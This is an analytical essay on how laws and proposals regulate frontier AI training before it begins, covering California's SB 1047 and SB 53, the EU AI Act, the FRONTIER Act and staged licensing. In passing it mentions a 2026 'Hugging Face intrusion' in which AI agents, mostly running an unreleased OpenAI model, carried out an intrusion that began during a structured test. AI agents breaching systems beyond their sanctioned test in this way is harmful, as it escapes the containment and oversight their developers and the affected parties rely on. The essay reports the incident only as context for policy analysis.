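The seventh duty was the only one that could forbid a training run. It concerned the risk of harm, which depends on containment as well as capability. A developer that suspected its model could design a pathogen could still have argued that the risk was reasonable, because the weights would be well protected and only vetted testers would use the model. A strict reader could have objected that the duty had no time limit and covered models that other people might derive from the developer's model. On that reading, the developer would have needed to consider what might happen years after training.

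Enforcing the prohibition would also have been difficult. The June text allowed a court to issue an injunction only after actual harm or in response to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. To stop a training run before it started, the Attorney General would have had to show such a risk from an untrained model.

### The catch-22 objection and the Senate's reply

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in spring 2024 that the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22", since they could not make the safety finding without training the model first. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted this objection in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April and rejected it. The bill required a developer to determine whether it could make the finding. A developer that could not make it could still train the model if it took the precautions.

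The committee expected that answer to be common because, given the power of these models, most developers would probably be unable to make the finding before training. Wiener also told the committee that without testing, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation. The finding was therefore unlikely to be much use to frontier developers before training, and its main use at that stage was to spare developers behind the frontier unnecessary work.

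The Senate committee read the bill's text correctly in its reply. Of the three claims that together amount to a ban, the bill rejected the first, that nobody may begin training without a certificate. But the committee said little about the duty not to start training while an unreasonable risk remained. It listed that duty in its summary, then wrote that the bill did not require a developer to stop if it could not make the finding. Both statements are true, but the bill would still have forbidden a training run if the developer could neither make the finding nor reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

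### Whether an honest developer could certify anything

Other critics accepted that the finding was optional but doubted that an honest developer could ever make it, even after training, because users can evade or remove a model's safeguards. A developer who certified its model as safe under penalty of perjury would be claiming more than it knew.

Supporters replied that developers should test the model without its safeguards, on the assumption that users will defeat them. If the model still cannot help cause a catastrophe, its safety does not depend on its refusals. Some thought developers could have given reasonable assurance of this for the best models of early 2024. They expected the assurance to become harder to give as models improved, and saw that as an advantage of the bill. In their view, a developer that could no longer give it honestly should restrict access to the model or keep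 it out of use.

This is a good answer after training, but before training the developer would still have to rely on the comparison or a forecast. The reply about perjury was stronger, because perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill protected a developer that made an honest mistake and reported it. But by June, a developer could not rely on an exemption if it had ignored a weakness in its testing that another developer or a recognised standards body had already identified.

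The industry group Chamber of Progress complained more broadly that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about imaginary threats and to guard against every conceivable harm. The Senate committee replied that leading researchers and company executives had warned of catastrophic risks. Those warnings show that the threats were worth taking seriously, but they do not help a developer decide which threats to test for. The committee conceded that parts of the bill were too vague, including the duty to follow "industry best practices" that hardly existed yet.

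### Why the Assembly removed the exemption

In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. It found the idea that developers should assess a model "before it exists" confusing, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce at length. The Senate committee had rejected an almost identical passage in April, which said "positive safety determination" instead of "limited duty exemption". The finding had since become optional, so the objection was weaker than when the Chamber first made it.

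The committee's other reason was that it saw the bill as resting on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them from every duty. But the committee also wrote that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might "end up being completely harmless". If so, the threshold would cover many models that needed no special precautions, and the exemption could free them from the duties one at a time. The committee preferred to let the new agency adjust the threshold from 2027, which would exempt or cover whole groups of models at once.

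The amendments also removed the duty to refrain from training while an unreasonable risk remained, and instead required developers to take "other reasonable measures" against such risks. The protocol still had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling serious harm. Developers therefore still had to consider what a future model might be able to do, even though they no longer had to make a formal finding about it.

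The amendments left the problem of later modifications largely unsolved. Under the new text, the original developer remained responsible for versions of its model that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the compute threshold. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It noted that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour, whereas leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

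### The final text and the veto

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version on 20 June and three more by late August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt a comprehensive safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They would also have had to publish how they would test for serious harm and when they would shut the model down, and file this with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

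The bill now required developers to assess, after training, whether the model itself was reasonably capable of causing serious harm, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. If an unreasonable risk remained, the California Legislature's final text prohibited developers from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. Earlier versions had applied this test only before "commercial, public, or widespread use", which could have left out a small group of employees using a new model for research. The final bill required the test before internal deployment, early enough to address most of the risks that a test before release would miss.

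The agency was also removed from the bill. The blogger Zvi notes in *Guide to SB 1047* that a nine-member board would have issued guidance and adjusted the compute threshold, and that developers would not have had to follow the guidance.

| Version | Before training | Could a developer train without a favourable finding? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Must decide whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Yes, with precautions, unless an unreasonable risk remained |
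| Later in April | May decide whether the model qualifies for an exemption, by the same standard | Yes, on the same terms |
| 5 June | May claim an exemption if it can "provide reasonable assurance" | Yes, on the same terms |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Must take precautions and adopt a protocol; no exemption | No finding about the model needed |
| Final text, August | Must adopt and publish a protocol and be able to shut the model down | No finding about the model needed |

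Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that his concerns were about which models the bill covered. By then the bill no longer required the finding that had prompted the catch-22 objection, so the veto is little evidence of whether such a requirement could have worked. California later enacted a different law on frontier models, SB 53.

### What the removal solved and what it gave up

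The Assembly committee removed the exemption for a poor reason, but doing so solved a serious problem that it did not discuss in its analysis. A developer that claimed the exemption before training did not have to meet the bill's security and shutdown requirements during training. If its forecast was wrong, it could have produced a hazardous model without the precautions intended for one. The good-faith clause was fair to a developer that made this mistake, but it did nothing to contain the model in the meantime. Suppose that training took four months and the developer discovered its mistake at the end. Because it had 30 days to report the mistake, it could have left the weights without the required protection for up to five months. Shutting the model down after that would not recover a stolen copy.

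Requiring basic security from everyone removed this danger and meant that no company's exemption depended on another's test results. The earlier versions did not specify what would happen to a follower if the reference model lost its exemption, for example because better elicitation revealed a capability that the first tests had missed.

Removing the exemption would have raised costs mainly for developers of harmless models. Some supporters of the bill had expected the exemption to apply often, since the first models over the threshold would probably not be hazardous, and thought that removing it made compliance more expensive without making anyone safer. They were right about the expense, because under the final text a developer whose tests found nothing would still have had to submit annual statements of compliance and, from 2026, pay for yearly outside audits. The developer would also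 have lost an incentive to test thoroughly, because a convincing negative result would no longer release it from these duties.

The bill could have avoided this tradeoff by requiring every developer to secure the weights and prepare for a shutdown during training, and by granting the exemption only after tests on the finished model. A follower could still have used the comparison before training to justify a simpler protocol or fewer tests at checkpoints, but not weaker security. If the forecast was wrong, the model would have been tested too little for a few months, but its weights would still have been protected.

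The loss of the duty to refrain from training is harder to assess. The duty was vague and would have been difficult to enforce, but it was the only provision that barred a developer from starting training if its precautions were inadequate. Under the final text, a developer could meet the requirements by adopting and publishing a protocol, and the strict prohibition applied only once the model existed and somebody could steal it.

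## What do present laws and bills ask for before training?

Current laws on frontier models do not require a developer to show, before training, that a model will lack hazardous capabilities. They cover models according to their training compute, because a developer can know that figure in advance. They mainly regulate the developer's procedures and seldom require a full test of the model until shortly before release.

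### Why laws count operations

A developer must plan a large training run well ahead because it has to reserve chips, electricity and money. Suppose it plans to use 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips will perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in about 58 days. The developer can check this total against the model's design. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, also needs about 10²⁶ operations.

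Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute tends to rise with capability and therefore with risk. It is easy to measure and hard to reduce without making the model worse, and companies that rent out chips can help verify it. A high threshold also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Evaluations of those models should then determine what precautions they need.

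Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Setting a threshold requires predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and researchers have predicted this poorly. Hooker also notes that small models often overtake much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, more than five times as many. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

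These positions are compatible if a threshold only determines who has to produce evidence. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that treats a model below the threshold as safe.

Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's side. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, having relied more on post-training. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 uses a compute threshold but calls for reviewing it every year and eventually replacing it with one based on capability. The company's reason, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, is that dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

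If a law used a capability threshold, a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its next model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a version of the bill that would have let the state's Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. The Attorney General would have had to consider how well developers could tell, before starting to train, whether they were covered. Legislators could use compute to trigger duties that apply before and during training, and measured capability to trigger later ones.

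### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold covers less of what is dangerous as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for the halving time of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of fivefold to less than twofold.

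The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| Years from now | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the threefold rate, a company could match today's model in two years with a ninth of the compute. The new model would fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in American state laws and barely exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. At the sixfold rate, a matching model would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months.

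How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Frontier companies keep increasing their compute, so the first model to gain a new hazardous capability will probably be far above the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover that model but miss models that reach the same capability with less compute a few years later. By then regulators should know that the capability exists and roughly what it takes to produce it, so they could lower the threshold if the law allowed them to.

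The main federal bill in the United States, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and let an official in the Department of Commerce raise it but not lower it. The official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though those gains are a reason to lower the threshold. Raising it could still make sense if many models above 10²⁶ operations turned out to be harmless.

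### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to giving a regulator a forecast of a model's capabilities before training. The process has four steps.

1. **The presumption.** The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model that falls below it.
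2. **The notification.** The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 advise providers to estimate the compute before the main pretraining run begins, and accept an error of up to 30 per cent. A company that has settled on a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations should therefore notify the Commission without waiting for training to reach 10²⁵.
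3. **The rebuttal.** With its notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough.
4. **The duties.** Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

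At the third step, the guidelines let a provider submit as evidence benchmark results that it expects the model to achieve, including predictions from scaling laws, as well as results already achieved. A provider can therefore try to rebut the presumption before the model exists.

This resembles the comparison in early versions of SB 1047, because the provider has to show that its model will be weaker than the best existing ones. It therefore helps companies well behind the frontier, but not those that expect to lead the field.

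A mistaken forecast would have similar consequences, because a provider whose argument the Commission accepted would be exempt from the Act's security duty for models with systemic risk. The European procedure is somewhat safer than SB 1047's because a regulator judges the evidence instead of letting the developer certify its own model.

A provider that notifies the Commission can start training without waiting for a reply. If its rebuttal fails, it must meet the extra duties but can still train the model.

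The Act is less clear about models that a developer keeps for itself, because most of its duties apply to models placed on the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator might have to settle whether the Act covered such a model before asking what the developer should have done.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes its duties only briefly, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices meet both the Code and California's law.

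A signatory must write a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework sets out levels of risk, defined partly by capabilities, and explains when the signatory will consider a risk unacceptable. It must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have already reached. This estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

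This requirement to forecast hazardous capabilities suits what forecasters can honestly provide, because a company can give a wide range and does not have to certify that a particular model will be harmless. The estimates would be more useful if the Commission compared them with what happened.

During training, the signatory runs quick evaluations at "trigger points" that it chooses in advance. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The Code therefore allows both the fixed intervals that Anthropic and OpenAI once promised and the more flexible schedules they use now. The Code also requires security against theft throughout the model's life, although the signatory can phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

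The full assessment comes before the model goes on the market. The signatory has to combine the test results with other evidence, leave a safety margin, and send the Commission a report on the model. The signatory can do less work if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the full process. The new model must then score no higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark. This is similar to the rule in SB 1047, except that here the signatory compares measured scores.

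Signatories of the Code also agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any rule in force comes to making training depend on a finding about risk. But the signatory judges the risks itself, using criteria it wrote. Before the first checkpoint, it would have to rely on forecasts and what it knows about earlier models, and the Code does not require a full assessment at that stage. The rule is therefore better at stopping a run that has produced worrying results than at preventing one from starting.

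### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states have since set most of the rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, how they secure unreleased weights, and how they manage risks from their own use of a model. The framework applies to a developer's frontier models in general, so the developer does not have to submit a new assessment before each training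 run.

A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another schedule it proposes. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a report on the model that includes the results of its assessments. These duties give the public some information about unreleased models, but the state does not review the evidence and decide whether the company may proceed.

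The Assembly committee's analysis shows how far legislators had moved from SB 1047. The version of the bill it examined in July 2025 set no standard for a developer's safety plan. The committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to. The July version also let a developer leave models out of its plan if it considered them harmless, provided it published how it made that judgement. This was a much weaker version of the old exemption, with no benchmark comparison and no penalty of perjury for a false certificate, though the bill did prohibit materially misleading statements about risk. The enacted law dropped the provision allowing developers to leave out models they considered harmless.

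New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text much closer to California's. New York also requires large developers to register with the state and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

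Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In its federal policy blueprint of June 2026, OpenAI treats the three states' frameworks as sharing requirements that Congress could adopt. Khan (2026) reproduces the blueprint with commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Amodei supported state laws of this kind but now considers transparency insufficient, because companies only have to describe and publish what they do.

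### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It is the only main federal proposal whose text sets a condition that a company must meet before developing a frontier model. A large developer must file a statement giving its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, renew it every year, and pay a fee. The statement contains nothing about the planned model. The penalty for training without one is $10,000 a day.

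Most of the bill's other duties resemble California's. A large developer, one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a framework that covers both release and internal use. It would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and hire an outside auditor every year. The transparency report on a new model would be due at or before release.

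The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would examine the company's precautions continuously and report at least every six months. It would judge whether the precautions are adequate, which under the bill means they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the examination covers internal use, the body could find a dangerous model before release, but the bill doesn't require an examination before any particular training run.

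The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" for a final order, but only a preliminary determination for a provisional one. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. If the company contested the order at a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify it.

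This reverses the burden in the rule that prompted the catch-22 objection. The government would have to show that a model is dangerous, instead of the developer having to prove that it is safe, and before training the government would have no test results to use as evidence. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and covers only models that someone has made available or used in commerce. A developer could argue that a planned model is not yet a frontier model, so there is nothing for the Secretary to suspend. A court might disagree, because the bill covers developers that have only begun a training run. In practice, the power to suspend would be most useful against a partly or fully trained model that had already alarmed its testers.

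The bill had not become law by December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, but not its full text. The original bill would have stopped states from adding new requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the revision would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

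*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Other federal proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require companies to be able to shut down certain AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, and covers an operator that offers the system to others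 only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The bill's test for coverage depends on the revenue a model has earned, so it can't apply before training. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because the intrusion began during a structured test, which the bill's definition of an incident excludes, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

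Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers in October 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the bill represents the framework Anthropic published with Amodei's essay in June. That framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Developers would test their models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluators, and secure the whole environment in which they develop models.

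Under the draft, an evaluator that found an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the threshold for deaths, injuries and damage is high, and was set by a company that the law would regulate. The draft would also bar every other federal body from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. It would give the government less freedom to act on a worrying forecast than the FRONTIER Act would, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

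OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. Khan points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be weak if the center lacked the capacity to finish its tests on time. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI systems are improving themselves, although the blueprint requires developers to evaluate both.

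In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the review to deploy a model in the United States. The tests would cover cyber-attacks, biological risks and deception. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

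Thirty days is enough for many tests, but the company will already have finished training and may have been using the model for months. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected instead that without penalties for refusing to take part, the result would be "a suggestion, not a standard".

### What each requires, and when

The table compares the main rules and proposals. A framework is a developer's written account of how it manages serious risks.

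| Law or proposal | Before training | Before internal deployment | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notification, based on planned compute; a forecast may support an exemption | No separate test, though duties on risk and security can apply during development | Evaluation of the model and assessment of its risks |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A framework, with estimates of when models will reach new levels of risk | Quick tests at trigger points the company has chosen | Full tests and a report to the Commission |
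| California's SB 53 (in force) | A general framework; nothing specific to the run | Procedures for internal use, with regular summaries of risk assessments | A public report with the results of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 | A general framework, plus registration in New York | Procedures in the company's framework | A public report on the model |
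| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Registration, based on company details; a general framework | Criteria for the decision, regular risk summaries, and outside verification for the largest companies | A public report with the results of risk assessments |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill (not passed) | Security for the development environment | Regular risk reports, reviewed by an independent evaluator | Tests of the model and independent evaluation |
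| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | No finding about the model | No separate approval | A federal evaluation that cannot block release |
| Hassabis's standards body (proposal) | Nothing | Nothing | Tests by the body, voluntary at first and later compulsory |

None of these makes permission to train depend on a finding about what the model will be able to do. The European Commission may consider a forecast, but only to excuse a provider from extra duties. The FRONTIER Act makes registration a condition for training, but any company can register without knowing anything about its next model. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban training until developers could show that it was safe.

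By avoiding the catch-22, legislators have left a gap that they could close without forecasting capabilities. The laws require companies to have security procedures, but they do not require a regulator to inspect the containment and monitoring for a particular run before it starts. Weaknesses in containment and monitoring were largely responsible for the incidents of 2026. The European notification can tell a regulator about a specific run in advance, so the Commission could ask providers to include how they will contain the model, monitor it and stop the run, all of which they should know by then.

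## Could training be licensed in stages, as aircraft, drugs and reactors are?

An aircraft has to fly before anyone can measure how it flies, and people have to take a drug before doctors can learn what it does to them. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators therefore let companies proceed before testing is complete, but they give permission in stages, each of which lets the applicant produce evidence for the next. A similar licence for AI could fill the gap that present laws leave before a training run.

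### What regulators know at the first stage

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate, which requires extensive flight tests. The manufacturer makes its first flights under an experimental certificate, which bars it from carrying paying passengers and requires it to test the aircraft over open water or thinly populated land. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the manufacturer to show, before the official flight tests, that the structure meets the FAA's requirements and that the aircraft matches the design it submitted. The manufacturer must also complete the necessary ground tests and submit a report on its own test flights.

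Engineers can calculate a great deal about a new aircraft from well-established physics, but they can't know exactly how it will handle until it flies. The Airbus A380 first flew in 2005, a year before Airbus bent one of its wings until it broke. The wing broke at about 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service, short of the 1.5 times the rules required. Calculations and ground tests were good enough for the first flight because the remaining risk fell mainly on a few test pilots who had accepted it.

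A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States must first file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains results from laboratory and animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it and can put the trial on hold. The first trial usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and mainly tests for harmful effects. Larger trials in patients come later.

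Animal results help set the first human dose. Suppose 62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is the highest dose that does rats no harm. Under FDA guidance from 2005, the company divides this by 6.2 to find the equivalent dose for a person, then by at least 10 for safety. The first volunteers receive no more than 1 milligram per kilogram, and doctors raise the dose only after watching for ill effects. Nobody yet knows what the drug does at full strength, but a small dose normally limits the harm, and the doctors can stop if ill effects appear.

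The traditional US process for licensing a nuclear reactor has two steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a construction permit based on a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the site, the main features of the design and the accidents the reactor must withstand. The applicant may leave some safety questions open if it identifies them, plans research to answer them, and satisfies the NRC that it will have the answers by the end of construction. The applicant then needs an operating licence, based on a final analysis, before it can load nuclear fuel. The NRC can accept an unfinished design at the first step because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down.

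Regulators of aircraft, drugs and reactors start by allowing activities whose possible harm is small even if predictions about the product are wrong, because few people are on board, the dose is low, or the reactor has no fuel. They don't require proof at the outset that the finished product is safe.

### The five phases of *Certified Safe*

The most detailed scheme of this kind for AI is *Certified Safe*, which adapts the FAA's process. An imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration, would apply it to any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The agency could also bring in a somewhat smaller model with an unusual design. The process has five phases:

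1. **Ideation.** The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much compute it intends to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here.
2. **Before training.** The developer applies for a Training Authorization. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the application and can demand any information it needs.
3. **Training.** Inspectors monitor the run. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must demonstrate before release, and on the tests that will demonstrate it.
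4. **Compliance.** The developer carries out the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones.
5. **After deployment.** The developer reports incidents and keeps testing the model. The agency inspects the company and can suspend or revoke the certificate.

Planning the final tests during training saves time. Drug trials can take a decade, partly because companies design each phase using the results of the one before. But a developer that plans the tests during training has to begin an expensive run without knowing exactly what it must show at the end.

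The Training Authorization is the part that bears on testing a model before it exists. An application for one has five components:

- **Model details:** the network design, the training data, everything else that affects performance, and the planned use of the model.
- **Training timeline:** the number of operations, with a schedule for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- **Checkpoint capability estimates:** predicted scores at several points during the run. Each has a tolerance range, and the developer must support it with evidence such as scaling laws and the results of earlier models.
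- **Safety measures:** quick tests at frequent checkpoints and thorough ones less often, with protections strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects.
- **Site security:** evidence that the data centre can resist the attackers that such a model would attract. The agency could certify a data centre in advance for models up to a given level.

The capability estimates matter most, because they determine how strong the safety measures and security have to be. If the board can't confirm that the developer's reasoning is sound, it will probably refuse the application. *Certified Safe* argues that developers would have good reason to forecast accurately, since overestimating capabilities means paying for protection they don't need and underestimating them risks a pause.

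Those incentives do less to keep the tolerance ranges narrow. Suppose again that forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the errors are independent and each range extends 9 points either side of the estimate, an honest developer would have a 90 per cent chance of falling outside at least one range over six checkpoints. Doubling the ranges reduces this to 24 per cent, but each range is then 36 points wide and could include both models that are little use to an attacker and models that are dangerous. *Certified Safe* would accept wide ranges for novel models and have developers narrow them during training. A regulator could discourage unnecessarily wide ranges by requiring enough security for a model at the top of the range.

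*Certified Safe* suggests that an early version of the scheme might require approval only before release, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. That seems to have happened already, judging by Anthropic's effort to secure Mythos.

### When a checkpoint falls outside its range

If a checkpoint's score falls outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its estimates for the rest of the run. It doesn't have to explain why the prediction was wrong, since that may be impossible. It can regain the board's confidence by predicting later checkpoints correctly, or by arguing that the new capabilities are no cause for concern. If the revised estimates are much higher, the developer must strengthen its safety measures and security.

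The board may pause training in extreme cases. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best existing performance only a third of the way through its run, with substantial improvement still to come. The board may also pause a run if it would probably have refused an application with the revised estimates.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to train a model on 50,000 chips for 120 days, using just over 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. The best existing model completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the company predicts that its own will complete 65 per cent. The agency approves a site and safety measures adequate for a model that scores up to 80 per cent.

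| Day | Original estimate (range) | Estimate revised after day 20 (range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% (5–18%) | – | 22% |
| 40 | 25% (15–35%) | 38% (28–48%) | 60% |
| 80 | 48% (38–58%) | 60% (50–70%) | – |
| 120 | 65% (55–75%) | 71% (62–80%) | – |

On day 20 the model scores slightly higher than forecast. The company revises its estimates, and training continues because the top of the new range for the finished model is still within the approved limit of 80 per cent. On day 40, with two-thirds of the run to go, the model completes 60 per cent of the tasks, as many as the best existing model. The revised forecast was also wrong, and the company's latest one puts the finished model above 90 per cent. The board would not have authorized a run with that forecast at that site, so it orders a pause.

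It has little time to do so. The score rose by 38 points in 20 days, or 1.9 points a day. If it keeps rising at that rate while the testers and the board deliberate for ten days, it will reach 79 per cent and pass the approved limit a day later. It would be safer to stop training automatically whenever a result is well above its range, and restart it when the board agrees, though this would also stop some harmless runs. If each chip costs $2 an hour, idle chips cost the company $2.4 million a day, or $72 million for a 30-day pause. During the pause, the company could move the weights to a more secure site, test the model more thoroughly, or apply for a shorter run.

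The pause comes in time because the company had filed estimates for the skill that proved surprising. If the model had instead been unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, and the application had covered only hacking and programming, every score might have stayed within its predicted range. The board would therefore have to require estimates for every hazardous capability it could think of, including those that no existing model has, which are the hardest to forecast.

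### How far the comparisons hold

AI's closest equivalent to aerodynamics is the scaling law, which predicts a model's loss much better than its capabilities. Engineers can also test a wing on the ground and expect it to behave much the same in flight, but nobody can work out what a model can do by testing its parts separately.

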